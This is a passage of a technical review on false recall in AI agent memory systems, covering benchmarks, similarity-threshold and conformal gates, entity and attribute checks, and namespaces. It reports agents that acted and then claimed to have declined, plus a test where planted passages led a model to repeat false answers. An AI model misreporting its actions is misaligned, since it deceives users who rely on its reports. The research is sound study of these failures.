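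Fact-checking is a closer test of this difficulty. The FEVER dataset contains claims to check against Wikipedia, some of which are labeled "not enough information". In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), one system labeled 24 of 34 such claims correctly when it searched only evidence that annotators had selected, but only 6 when it searched a full snapshot of Wikipedia. On a second version of the dataset, the number fell from 25 to 8 out of 31. A full encyclopedia has related text for almost any claim, which probably led the system to give a verdict, although the added text may also have settled a few of the claims. A personal store that grows from a few notes to years of messages may cause the same problem.

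Encouraging a model more strongly to abstain can remove more right answers than wrong ones. Before settling on their final prompt, Poikarayil and colleagues tried one that encouraged Qwen2.5-7B to answer "unknown" when unsure. The table compares the two prompts on the 74 questions where both the current and the outdated statement were present.

| Answer | Prompt that encouraged "unknown" | Final prompt |
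|---|---|---|
| Current value | 9 | 33 |
| Outdated value | 27 | 41 |
| Unknown | 38 | 0 |

The first prompt led to 14 fewer outdated answers but also 24 fewer correct ones. Three quarters of the answers the model still gave were outdated, so an answer other than "unknown" was a poor sign that the model was right. Even when the prompt contained only the current statement, the model answered "unknown" to 46 of the 74 questions. The invented facts may have contributed to this, since the claim that Harare is the capital of France contradicts common knowledge, while a user's meeting time would not.

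### Errors that look like memories

Spencer collected 972 answers from each memory system, with a Claude Haiku model as the reader, and divided the errors into specific wrong answers and abstentions. The most accurate system made 132 errors, of which 124 (93.9 percent) were specific wrong answers and 8 were abstentions. A plain embedding search made 263 errors, of which 165 (62.7 percent) were specific wrong answers.

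The more accurate system still gave specific wrong answers less often, on 12.8 percent of all questions compared with 17.0 percent for the embedding search. Excluding abstentions, 12.9 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with 18.9 percent. But its users would almost never see it decline to answer, so they would have little reason to doubt it.

A second judge, a model from a different company, marked more answers wrong. With this judge, specific wrong answers made up 85.4 percent of the most accurate system's errors and 62.5 percent of the embedding search's. But all four memory systems gave specific wrong answers to about 23 or 24 percent of questions, so the accurate system's overall advantage depends on the judge. Some errors also occurred because a system stored a fact badly or failed to find it, so these figures don't isolate what the reader model does with a wrong record.

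### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence on how often models repeat wrong records comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading commercial ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, tested four stronger models. Across 16 scenarios, they added a particular record to the prompt or withheld it, then checked whether the answer contained a specific detail from that record. Some records were relevant to the question but should not have been used, for example because they belonged to someone else or were out of date.

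The table shows how many percentage points more often the detail appeared in the answer when the record was in the prompt.

| Reader model | Relevant record that it may use | Relevant record that is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +90.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +81.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +81.3 | +15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +96.9 | +12.5 |

All four models distinguished well between the two kinds of record. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear rise in disclosure of off-limits details, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.1 to 31.2 points. The estimate for Claude Opus 5 was almost as large, but its interval included zero. Only four scenarios tested relevant records that were off limits, so neither that result nor the zero estimates for the other two models show that a model is safe. The scoring also matched exact wording, so it would miss paraphrased details.

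These results suggest that c is much lower for strong models than for the 7B model that repeated someone else's value every time. The comparison is rough, because the 7B model had to complete a sentence and the two tests used different records.

Stronger models still seem to benefit from a prompt with fewer wrong records. On 1,523 questions from two public benchmarks, Wang and colleagues compared a search over all users' records with a search limited to the right user's records. The limited search raised accuracy by 5.3 to 6.8 points for three recent models. It also found more of the records needed to answer, so the gain doesn't come only from removing other users' records.

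Leading models often fail to stop when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that required tools such as file search or email. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and decline the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should complete and 59.1 percent of those they should decline.

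Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight types, with an average of 28 percent of pairs correct. In one such task, a file's data gives its version as 2024, while the official registry lists 2025. The agent should point out the conflict, but many agents wrote the requested briefing anyway. Two records of a standup time conflict in a similar way, but their dates usually resolve it, so the agent can answer 10:45 without declining. The benchmark tests tool use, not recall from a memory store, so its scores can't be used as estimates of c.

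Among tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, the agent had already received that information from a tool in 74 percent of the failures. For memory, this suggests that putting a date or a name in the prompt does not ensure that the model acts on it.

Recent Claude and Gemini versions declined correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at declining them. None of these tests covers the strongest models available in December 2026, so developers would need to test an upgrade to know whether it reduces false recall.

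Liu and colleagues also found 115 runs in which the agent took the action and then claimed to have declined. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly one in ten tasks where they should have left something unchanged. An agent with calendar access could likewise send invitations for 9:30 and then tell the user it had held off because the time was uncertain.

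## Rejecting weak matches by similarity score

A reader model often repeats a wrong record once it is in the prompt, so many checks try to keep such records out. The simplest check uses the search score. If the best record scores below a fixed threshold, the software passes no records to the reader model, and the agent can reply that it has nothing on the subject. This check needs no extra model and takes almost no time.

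The right threshold depends on the kind of score. With BM25, a long question can score higher than a short one without matching any better. In the four-record store, any threshold that rejects the unanswerable question about Maria's blood type (2.41) also rejects "Which food makes Maria ill?" (1.20), which record 3 answers. Cosine similarity has a fixed range, but scores from different embedding models fall in different parts of it, so a threshold tuned for one model may be useless for another. A combined search that merges two lists by position has to apply the threshold before the merge, while the original scores are still available.

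### Setting the threshold on known questions

To set a threshold, a developer can collect questions whose answers are in the store, note the best score for each, and choose a value that most of them reach. Conformal calibration is a rule for making that choice:

1. Choose α, the acceptable share of answerable questions to lose, such as 0.1.
2. Search the store with n answerable questions and sort their best scores from lowest to highest.
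3. Calculate j = α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. Use the j-th lowest score as the threshold, and withhold the records for any question whose best score is below it.

With 50 questions and α = 0.1, α(n + 1) is 5.1, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new answerable question of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the 51 positions among the 50 known scores. Five of those positions are below the threshold, so the chance that the gate rejects the question is 5/51, or 9.8 percent. The scores don't have to follow any particular distribution. With fewer than nine questions, j is zero and the gate rejects nothing.

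The rule guarantees that the gate keeps at least 90 percent of answerable questions on average, as long as new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. The average is over possible calibration sets, so a single set can give a threshold that rejects more than 10 percent of them.

The guarantee doesn't cover unanswerable questions, because the rule never uses any. A gate could keep 90 percent of both answerable and unanswerable questions. The guarantee also doesn't ensure correct answers, since a question can pass because of a high-scoring record about the wrong person.

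The gate also becomes less effective as the store grows, because adding a record can raise the best cosine similarity for a question but never lower it. An unanswerable question that the gate rejected in March may pass in June if the user has mentioned something similar since then.

*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) calibrates scores for single passages instead of whole questions. It sets the minimum score for accepting a passage at a percentile of the scores of passages from the wrong documents. A low error rate per passage can still mean a high error rate per question. If 5 percent of wrong passages meet the minimum and each search returns five wrong passages, at least one could be accepted for up to 25 percent of questions.

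### What a calibrated threshold catches

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested the conformal rule offline on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The store held 950 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension dataset. They asked 100 questions of each of three kinds. The in-topic unanswerable questions came from SQuAD 2.0, whose writers made them look answerable from a particular passage. The out-of-scope questions were about seven articles left out of the store.

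They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 2,000 times, and the threshold averaged 0.50. In the table, AUROC measures how well the best score separates answerable questions from the kind of question in each row.

| Kind of question | Mean best score (standard deviation) | AUROC | Rejected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.60 (0.07) | – | 9% |
| In-topic unanswerable | 0.56 (0.08) | 0.68 | 28% |
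| Out-of-scope | 0.44 (0.05) | 0.97 | 88% |

The gate rejected most out-of-scope questions but let through nearly three quarters of the in-topic unanswerable ones. Mean scores for in-topic unanswerable and answerable questions differ by only 0.04, about half the standard deviation within each group. A stricter threshold would not solve this. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, raising it to 0.56 would reject half of the in-topic unanswerable questions, but also about 28 percent of the answerable ones.

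Suppose an agent gets 1,000 questions, of which 200 are in-topic unanswerable and the rest are answerable. At the measured rates, the gate would sort them as follows:

| | Passed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 800 answerable | 728 | 72 |
| 200 in-topic unanswerable | 144 | 56 |

More than half of the 128 refusals would be mistakes. Unanswerable questions would still make up 16.5 percent of those that pass, down from 20 percent of all questions. The gate would refuse more unanswerable questions than answerable ones only if at least a quarter of all questions were in-topic but unanswerable. If the 200 unanswerable questions were out-of-scope instead, the gate would refuse 176 of them.

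The gate lost an average of 9 percent of answerable questions across the splits. In 39 percent of splits, it lost more than 10 percent of the answerable questions in the test half, and in the worst 2.5 percent of splits it lost about 23 percent or more. Each half had only 50 answerable questions, so some of this variation is due to chance in which questions fell in the test half. Even so, a developer who calibrates on 50 questions can't count on keeping 90 percent of answerable questions.

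These rates may not hold for personal memory. The out-of-scope questions cover only seven articles, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis didn't check whether other passages in the store answered any of the questions labelled unanswerable.

### What the gate adds to the reader model

The study also measured how often the reader models declined to answer without the gate. The prompt told them to answer only from the retrieved passages and otherwise to reply that the question was unanswerable. With three passages in the prompt, models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters declined almost all out-of-scope questions, but only 47, 66 and 71 percent of the in-topic unanswerable ones. The gate is therefore most accurate on out-of-scope questions, which these models already decline almost every time.

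Before adding the gate, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis introduced a rule that counts a response as a refusal if it cites a passage but contains no answer. With this rule, the 7B model declined 77 percent of in-topic unanswerable questions. The gate raised this to 84 percent but lowered the share of answerable questions that the model got right from 75 to 68 percent. Both changes are uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 3 to 13 percentage points for the gain and 2 to 13 for the loss. In the example with 1,000 questions, the gate would prevent 14 answers to unanswerable questions and lose 56 correct answers.

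The gate can still save time by rejecting out-of-scope questions before the reader model runs. On this device, searching took about 0.7 seconds, while the 7B model typically needed 50 seconds for a full response. The gate also works the same way with any reader model.

A high score means only that a record resembles the question. In another test, the researchers took 30 questions and, for each one, planted passages that repeated the question and gave a false answer. The best scores averaged 0.80, far above the threshold. The 3B model, which had answered all 30 questions correctly before, gave the false answer to 14, and the gate stopped none of those answers.

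Similarity seems to be much better for choosing records than for predicting errors. *The Geometry of Agent Memory* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini different parts of the LoCoMo conversations. The model got 50.1 percent of questions right with the 15 messages closest to the question, 5.1 percent with 15 random ones, and 0.3 percent with the 15 farthest. But when the model had the whole conversation, the similarity of the closest message only weakly predicted which questions it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.603 for single-hop questions and near chance for multi-hop, temporal and open-domain ones. The experiment tested whether answers were correct, not whether the store held them.

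The same paper ranked questions by a trained estimate of whether the answer would be correct. Keeping only the top 30 percent raised accuracy from 73.4 to 84.1 percent. Per 100 questions, that avoids about 22 wrong answers but gives up about 48 correct ones.

### Scores from other models

If embedding similarity can't separate in-topic unanswerable questions from answerable ones, perhaps another score can. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, compared three:

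- The bi-encoder score is ordinary embedding similarity.
- The cross-encoder score is a relevance rating from the kind of model that many systems use as a reranker.
- The question-answering margin comes from a model that marks the answer in a passage. The model also scores the option that the passage contains no answer, and the margin compares this with its score for the best answer it found.

The table shows how well each score separated answerable from unanswerable questions on SQuAD 2.0 and on 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches.

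| Score | AUROC on SQuAD 2.0 | AUROC on MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Question-answering margin | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The question-answering model was trained on SQuAD and the cross-encoder on MS MARCO. Each ranked first on the dataset it was trained on and last on the other.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that developers must calibrate a gate on data from its own domain. But calibration only moves the threshold and doesn't change how the score ranks questions, so no threshold will work well if the AUROC is 0.63. A developer also has to choose the score by testing it on unanswerable questions from the same domain. Few off-the-shelf models have been trained on anything like one user's messages, so the results on the unfamiliar datasets, 0.63 and 0.70, are probably a better guide to personal memory than 0.83 and 0.86.

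### Comparing the best record with the rest

A margin gate checks whether the best record stands out from the others. This accounts for some questions producing higher scores than others. Deng and Sinchaisri tested a gate that requires the best record to score at least τ times the average of the shortlisted records and to contain at least a third of the question's content words.

On LoCoMo, with τ set to 1.5, the gate caught 95.0 percent of the 1,800 questions taken from other people's conversations, but it also withheld the records for 73.9 percent of answerable questions. At these rates, in a mix of 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions, it would catch 190 of the unanswerable ones and withhold the records for 591 of the answerable ones. Raising τ caught more unanswerable questions but withheld the records for more answerable ones.

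Many of the withheld prompts would have been useless anyway, because without the gate the search put the right value into only 22.0 percent of prompts for answerable questions. With the gate, this fell to 9.9 percent. The gate withheld about 55 percent of the prompts that contained the right value and 79 percent of those that didn't, so it separated the two groups better than chance.

On Deng and Sinchaisri's controlled benchmark, the gate caught none of the 60 unanswerable requests about people with the same first name, and it withheld 15.8 percent of answerable requests. It also caught none at other settings of τ, up to 5.

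The four-record store helps to explain this. The table uses BM25 scores without length normalization and takes the average over all four records.

| Question | Is the answer stored? | Best score ÷ average | Content words in the best record |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is Alex Chen's standup? | Yes | 2.0 | 3 of 3 |
| What is Nora Brooks allergic to? | No | 2.0 | 1 of 3 |
| What is Daniel Brooks allergic to? | No | 2.7 | 2 of 3 |
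| What is Maria Lopez's blood type? | No | 4.0 | 2 of 4 |

With τ at 1.5, all four questions pass. With τ at 2.5, the gate withholds the records for the answerable question but still passes those for the questions about Daniel's allergy and Maria's blood type. The standup question ties for the lowest ratio because two records match it equally well, which raises the average. The record of Maria's allergy stands out for the blood type question because no other record is about her. A large margin can therefore mean simply that the store holds a single record about the person.

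Deng and Sinchaisri also tried a relative cut-off, which drops every record that scores below 70 percent of the top score. On the main benchmark, this lowered the share of prompts containing a value from the wrong person from 12.1 to 0.8 percent, and 99.2 percent of prompts still contained the right value. But the cut-off can't detect when the answer was never stored, because the top-scoring record always passes. The search still returned records for all 60 unanswerable requests. A gate that identifies the requested slot, covered in the next section, caught all 60.

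### Reranking and the problem of refilling the prompt

A reranker can also supply the score for a threshold. The system in *MeVe* (Ottem, 2025) first finds 20 candidates by embedding search. A cross-encoder then gives each candidate a score from 0 to 1, and the system drops those below 0.5. If fewer than three remain, a keyword search adds more. Finally, the system removes near-duplicates and limits the total length.

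In a test on sentences from 100 Wikipedia articles, the cross-encoder typically rejected every candidate for general-knowledge questions. The keyword search then refilled the prompt, often with text that had little or nothing to do with the question. Ottem considers the 0.5 threshold too strict and suggests adjusting it or using a cross-encoder suited to the subject.

The refill can cause hallucinated recall even with a perfect threshold. If the cross-encoder correctly rejects all four records for the question about Nora Brooks, a keyword search brings back Maria's allergy and Daniel's job. The agent then doesn't see the empty result, which is the evidence that the answer is missing. A second search is reasonable in case the first one missed something, but its results should pass the same threshold.

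*MeVe* shortened the retrieved text from an average of 189 tokens to 80 on the Wikipedia questions. Ottem didn't test whether this improved a real reader model's answers. In place of a reader model, a simple program chose the sentence with the most words in common with the question.

Reranking without a threshold can make false recall more likely. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) tested this on 209 of LoCoMo's adversarial questions. The reader model abstained on 63.6 percent of the questions when given the top three records from a plain embedding search, 54.1 percent when a reranker called Jev chose the three records, and 48.8 percent when a language model chose them. The paper's explanation is that relevant-looking records make the reader model less likely to answer that something never came up. For the question about Caroline's charity race, for example, a better reranker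 is more likely to put Melanie's remark first.

With 20 records, the pattern disappeared. Abstention was 47.8 percent with plain search, 49.3 percent with Jev and 53.1 percent with the language model. On *LongMemEval*, also with 20 records, Jev lowered abstention from 70.0 to 63.3 percent. If those percentages cover all 30 abstention questions, the difference is only two answers. So the evidence that reranking does harm comes mainly from short lists.

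### Learning when to insert a memory

*Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) describes a learned gate that combines similarity with other evidence, for coding agents that store past errors and their fixes. Similar errors can need different fixes. In Iscan's own work, a locked database and an outdated database structure produced almost identical logs. An agent that retrieved the wrong fix could run the wrong commands or edit the wrong files.

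The gate bases each decision on 16 numbers, including the best score, its lead over the second-best, and how evenly the scores are spread. Others measure whether the commands, file paths and error traces match, how often memories were wrong in similar situations, and how much time and text the memory would add. The gate then chooses one of seven actions. Four insert memory in some form, and the other three are continuing without memory, abstaining, and asking for feedback.

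The gate learns from rewards. It earns 2 points for a memory if tests confirm the fix, or 1 point if the agent or user accepts it. It earns 0.5 points for correctly abstaining. It loses 4 points for a wrong memory and 1 point for a rejected one, with small deductions for time and length.

These rewards imply a minimum level of confidence. Suppose a memory is right with probability p, a right one earns both positive rewards, and a wrong one costs 4 points. Abstaining earns 0.5 if the memory is wrong. Leaving out the small costs, the gate should insert the memory when

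3p − 4(1 − p) > 0.5(1 − p)

This holds when p is above 0.6. A developer who considers wrong memories more harmful can raise the penalty, which raises the minimum. With a penalty of 8 points, the minimum would be about 0.74.

Iscan compared methods on a replay of 40 events, run twice. A decision counted as successful if it reused a suitable memory or safely abstained.

| Method | Successful decisions | False insertions | Abstentions |
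|---|---|---|---|
| Always insert the best match | 50.0% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Fixed search with a threshold | 35.0% | 2.5% | 75.0% |
| Simpler learned gate | 60.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Full learned gate | 62.5% | 0.0% | 35.0% |

When Iscan removed abstention and the other options that insert nothing, the full gate's false insertion rate rose from 0.0 to 17.5 percent, the same as always inserting. This shows that being able to refuse is useful, but it doesn't show that the 16 numbers are, because the simpler gate also made no false insertions and its success rate was only 2.5 points lower, a difference of two decisions out of 80.

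A plain threshold also matched the learned gate on 32 cases designed to look like a stored memory but need a different fix. Neither made a false insertion, while always inserting was harmful in 75 percent of cases. The learned gate's advantage in the replay was abstaining less than half as often as the threshold.

The gate was much too cautious in another test, where it refused all 56 cases and 42.9 percent of the refusals were wrong. All the tests were small and used prepared labels instead of a working coding agent, so they don't measure how often the gate would prevent a bad repair in practice.

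### Can one threshold work for every question?

Anyone who uses a fixed threshold assumes that the same score means the same thing for every question. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, examined what an embedding needs for this to be true. They start from a table A with a row for each question and a column for each record. An entry is 1 if the record is relevant to the question and 0 if it isn't, so a question with no stored answer has a row of zeros.

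The score for a question and a record is the dot product of their embeddings, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The globally thresholdable rank of A is the smallest number of dimensions (numbers per embedding) in which one score threshold can separate all the 1s from all the 0s. The row-wise thresholdable rank lets each question have its own threshold. For tables of 0s and 1s, the row-wise rank is also the smallest number of dimensions in which every question's relevant records can score higher than its irrelevant ones.

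Weller and colleagues relate both to the sign rank, the smallest number of dimensions in which every relevant pair can have a positive score and every other pair a negative one:

sign rank − 1 ≤ row-wise rank ≤ global rank ≤ sign rank

Embeddings that use one threshold for all questions need at most one more dimension than embeddings that use a separate threshold for each. If question i needs its own threshold τᵢ, we can append −τᵢ to its embedding and 1 to every record's embedding. This lowers each of the question's scores by τᵢ, so zero works as the threshold for every question. It also works for cosine similarity, because scaling an embedding to unit length doesn't change a score's sign.

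If each question has at most one relevant record, three-dimensional embeddings are enough, in principle, that a single similarity threshold could identify every unanswerable question. The records can be placed at different points on a circle. A straight line can then separate any one record from all the others, and for a question with no answer, the line can miss the circle. Two numbers give the line's direction and a third gives its position, so three numbers can represent each question.

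This construction requires someone to know the right records in advance and choose the embeddings to fit. A real embedding model has to produce them from the text alone, including for questions and records it has never seen. Weller and colleagues show how large the gap between chosen and model-produced embeddings can be with LIMIT, a test made of simple statements about what people like. Its small version has 46 records and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?", each with two relevant records. Twelve dimensions were enough when the researchers adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the answers. The models they tested produce embeddings of 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, but even the best model found fewer than 60 percent of the relevant records in its top two results.

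More complicated stores can also reach a true geometric limit. For any number of dimensions, some tables have a sign rank too high for those dimensions to represent, and setting a separate threshold for each question reduces the number of dimensions needed by at most one. The sign rank of a given table is hard to calculate, so a developer usually can't tell how close a store is to this limit.

The bounds also apply only to perfect separation. A developer might accept a gate that misclassifies 5 percent of questions, but Weller and colleagues do not determine how many dimensions that would take.

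## Checking that the named person, item or attribute exists in memory

For the question "What is Daniel Brooks allergic to?", a similarity search returns Daniel's job and Maria's allergy. An existence check instead looks for an allergy stored for Daniel Brooks. If there is none, the agent declines to answer.

### Looking up the name and the attribute

The check needs an index of which attributes the store holds for each person or thing. If a system already assigns keys to facts so that it can retire old values, the index can reuse those keys. The index for the four-record store has three entries.

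| Entity | Attribute | Current record |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Chen | Standup time | 2 |
| Maria Lopez | Allergy | 3 |
| Daniel Brooks | Job | 4 |

When a question arrives, the software takes these steps:

1. Extract the name and the attribute from the question.
2. Resolve aliases, which means converting the name to the form used in the index.
3. Look up the name. If it is missing, withhold all records and abstain.
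4. Look up the attribute under that name. If it is missing, abstain.
5. Otherwise, pass the listed record to the reader model.

The question about Nora Brooks stops at step 3 because the index has no Nora Brooks. Daniel's surname and Maria's allergy, which misled the keyword search, have no effect here. The questions about Maria Lopez's blood type and Daniel's allergy would both pass a check on the name alone, and they do pass step 3, but they stop at step 4.

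Knowing which step failed also lets the agent give a more useful reply. The user can check the name after reading "I have no record of a Nora Brooks", or ask Maria after reading "I have no blood type for Maria Lopez". The agent can also mention a related record, as long as it says whose it is. Garg and colleagues allow this in their grading of *MemFail*.

### Nicknames, misspellings and two people called Alex

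Exact lookup fails when the user's wording differs from the index, or when a name fits the wrong person.

| Question | What the lookup finds | Result | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which office does Danny run? | No "Danny" | Needless refusal | Lisbon |
| What is Maria Lopes allergic to? | No "Maria Lopes" | Needless refusal | Shellfish |
| Which food makes Maria Lopez ill? | No "food that makes her ill" | Needless refusal | Shellfish |
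| When is Alex's standup? (meaning Alex Moreno) | Alex Chen's standup time | 10:45 | No record of Alex Moreno's standup |

A list of known nicknames lets the agent find Daniel Brooks when a user asks about Danny, once someone has told it that they are the same person. Approximate spelling lets it find Maria Lopez when a user mistypes her name as Maria Lopes, but it would also return Lopez's allergy when the user means a real Maria Lopes. Asking "Do you mean Maria Lopez?" keeps the agent from missing the right record or using the wrong one, but adds an extra message.

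The question about Alex is more dangerous because a wrong answer passes the check. Deng and Sinchaisri treat a name as ambiguous only if it matches at least two stored people. If Alex Moreno has never been mentioned, "Alex" matches only Alex Chen, so their software doesn't ask which Alex is meant.

Their alias rule can cause a similar error. It treats two stored names as the same if one contains every word of the other, which correctly joins "halcyon" and "the halcyon", two names for one project. But it would also join a record saved under just "Alex" to Alex Chen's records, even if the user meant Alex Moreno.

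*Time and Space* (2026), a design for personal agents, keeps every possible match for a name until there is enough evidence to choose one. In its example, a user calls both her mother and her mother-in-law "mom". A bank transfer labelled "mom living expenses" suggests the recipient is one of the two, but doesn't show which. If the software picks one when it saves the record, a mistake is hard to correct with later evidence, because a wrong link looks the same as a right one.

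Attributes vary in wording even more than names do. One remedy is to compare the question with the stored attribute names by embedding similarity. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, tried this on a related task, judging whether a store holds outdated information about the subject of a question. They tested each of 148 questions on three versions of a store that differed in one attribute, so the wording of the question couldn't give away the answer. The judge, either a similarity lookup or a language model, received attribute names and record counts but no stored values.

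The lists averaged only 2.6 names. On questions where the list named the outdated attribute, the similarity lookup reached an AUROC of 0.92, and none of five language models reliably beat it. When Mullick and Tüzün lengthened the list to 60 names, the lookup's AUROC fell to 0.74, while two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, lost only 0.06 to 0.07. Looking up similar attribute names therefore has the same weakness as searching for similar records, because a longer list contains more near matches.

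The test also shows that the results depend heavily on what the memory system wrote down, since even a better model can't look up an attribute that the index leaves out. The lists above came from the researchers' records of what each store contained. When those were replaced with the information that one memory system, FR-Bank, had saved about itself, the lookup's score fell from 0.75 to 0.59 on a larger set of questions, and the score of the language model Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

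### Asking when more than one person fits

If the store holds two people called Alex, abstaining is unhelpful and choosing one is risky. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system from Amazon that can also ask the user. The system gathers the people or companies that the question might mean, then follows a fixed rule.

| Remaining candidates | Current value for the attribute | Action |
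|---|---|---|
| Two or more | – | Ask which one |
| None | – | Abstain |
| One | None | Abstain |
| One | One, never changed | Answer |
| One | One, which replaced an earlier value | Answer and mention the change |

DISCERN also asks for clarification when the exact name is missing but a similar one is stored, which suits the "Maria Lopes" case. It never merges similar names. It keeps Zephyron Cloud Solutions, with revenue of $5.1 billion, separate from Zephyron Cloud Systems, with $18 million, and links the two as easy to confuse. This occasionally leaves duplicate entries for one company, which the system can sort out when a question arrives, whereas a wrong merge could permanently attach the $18 million to the wrong company.

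Ahuja and colleagues tested DISCERN on 310 questions about sales accounts, of which 100 had no stored answer. These were about an attribute that a real company lacked, or about a similarly named company that nobody had discussed. DISCERN declined or asked for clarification on about 91 of the 100 and wrongly declined about 6 of the 210 answerable questions. The corresponding counts for the runner-up, HippoRAG2, were 73 and 9. Mem0 declined 99 of the unanswerable questions but also 87 percent of the answerable ones.

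DISCERN ranks first on answerable questions only because of how Ahuja and colleagues weight them. They give four types of question equal weight, so the 15 questions that call for clarification count as much as the 84 about stable facts. DISCERN got about 12 of those 15 right, and no other system got more than 6. Across all 210 questions, however, it got about 184 right, compared with 189 for an ordinary system that extracts and retrieves facts. On the 71 questions designed to reveal leaks between similar names, DISCERN scored 81.7 percent, and the best system scored 90.1 percent.

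The rule also depends on an index that a language model built. If the model never recorded an attribute, or filed it under the wrong company, DISCERN applies the rule correctly to a faulty index.

### Choosing one person's records

Deng and Sinchaisri's software completes messages the user is writing, so its input includes the recipient, which an ordinary question lacks. They used the recipient in three rules for choosing which records to pass to the reader model.

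The participant filter keeps only facts about the recipient. When the user writes to Alex Chen, it removes everything about Alex Moreno. But when the user writes to Maria about Alex Chen's standup, it removes the standup time. On 200 requests about a third party, the filter found the right value only 2.0 percent of the time.

The identity posterior instead scores each person, e, whom an ambiguous name could mean:

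ψ(e) = in(e) + Σₚ [w(p, e) / Σᵥ w(p, v)] + 0.25 · 2^(−d/30)

π(e) = exp(ψ(e) / 0.5) / Σ exp(ψ(e′) / 0.5)

The term in(e) is 1 if e is a recipient of the message and 0 otherwise. The middle term sums, over all recipients p, the share of p's links in the memory that lead to e. The link strength w reflects how closely the memory associates two people. The last term favours people mentioned recently, where d is the number of days since the latest current fact about e. The second formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The software keeps records about the person with the largest share, plus records that concern none of the candidates.

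Suppose the store now holds standup times for both Alexes, and the user is writing to Maria. Alex Chen accounts for 30 percent of Maria's links and last came up 30 days ago, so Chen's score is 0.30 + 0.125 = 0.425. Alex Moreno has no link to Maria but came up today, so Moreno's score is 0.25. Their shares are 0.59 and 0.41. The rule removes all of Moreno's records even though the evidence barely favours Chen, so it would make more sense to ask the user which Alex they mean.

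The rule still worked well on the benchmark. The table shows how the rules compare.

| Rule | Prompts with a wrong person's value | Third-party facts found | Abstained on 60 unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 98.5% | 0 |
| Participant filter | 0% | 2.0% | 0 |
| Identity posterior | 3.2% | 98.5% | 0 |
| Identity posterior and slot gate | 3.2% | 98.5% | 60 |

Deng and Sinchaisri also had a 7-billion-parameter language model choose between people with the same name. On a subset of 480 requests, it kept out the wrong people's values as well as the posterior did, but it lost more of the correct values. The slowest 1 percent of requests took about two seconds or longer.

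The 60 unanswerable requests ask for a room that nobody has mentioned, so choosing the right person can't help, as even the right Alex has only a standup time on record. The slot gate catches these requests by checking the attribute. It classifies "the standup with Alex is in" as needing a room and "the standup with Alex is at" as needing a time. It passes nothing unless a retrieved record gives that attribute for a person with a large enough share. It withheld records for only 0.2 percent of answerable requests.

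Setting the required share anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 gave the same results, but at 0.7 the gate withheld the records for 25.7 percent of answerable requests. In the example above, Alex Chen's share of 0.59 would pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.7.

The slot gate did much better than the margin gate, which caught none of the 60 requests, but the slot gate relied on a known list of six slots. Deng and Sinchaisri wrote the requests from templates, and the rule for recognising slots was right every time. LoCoMo has no such list, so they couldn't run the gate on it. A developer could list the slots for a scheduling assistant, but could hardly list everything a person might mention to a general assistant.

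Shared names also limited the identity checks on LoCoMo. Three of its ten conversations have a speaker called John, and the software stored each of them as "john". When all ten conversations were in one store, 54.3 percent of prompts for questions about speakers who share a name included a record from the conversation of another speaker with that name. The participant filter reduced this to 30.1 percent. The posterior had no effect because people with the same name were treated as a single candidate. With a variant based on whom each speaker is discussed with, the share was 54.8 percent.

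If the store has already combined different people's records, no rule applied at question time can reliably separate them. The software has to give each person a separate identifier when it saves the record, for example from a contact list or an account, and treat the name only as a label.

### Limiting the search to the right user's records

A namespace applies this idea to whole sets of records. It is a trusted label, such as an account, profile or project, that identifies where a record came from. The software takes this label from the login or the source instead of inferring it from the text.

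Wang and colleagues distinguish a record's relevance from its admissibility, meaning whether an agent may use it for a given request. In one of their examples, the question is which seasonal ingredients Monica chose at the market. A remark about smoked trout, greens and a morning at the market seems to fit, but it belongs to Dr. Marcus Ellison, which the remark itself does not show.

One experiment compared searching everyone's records with searching only the right namespace, using 3,767 questions and about 183,000 records. Restricting the search raised the share of required evidence in the top 20 results from 43.2 to 53.3 percent. Every required record had the correct label, so removing other people's records could not lower its rank, and the experiment measures only the size of the benefit. Searching a random selection of records of the same size found only 6.1 percent of the evidence,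 so the gain didn't come simply from having fewer records.

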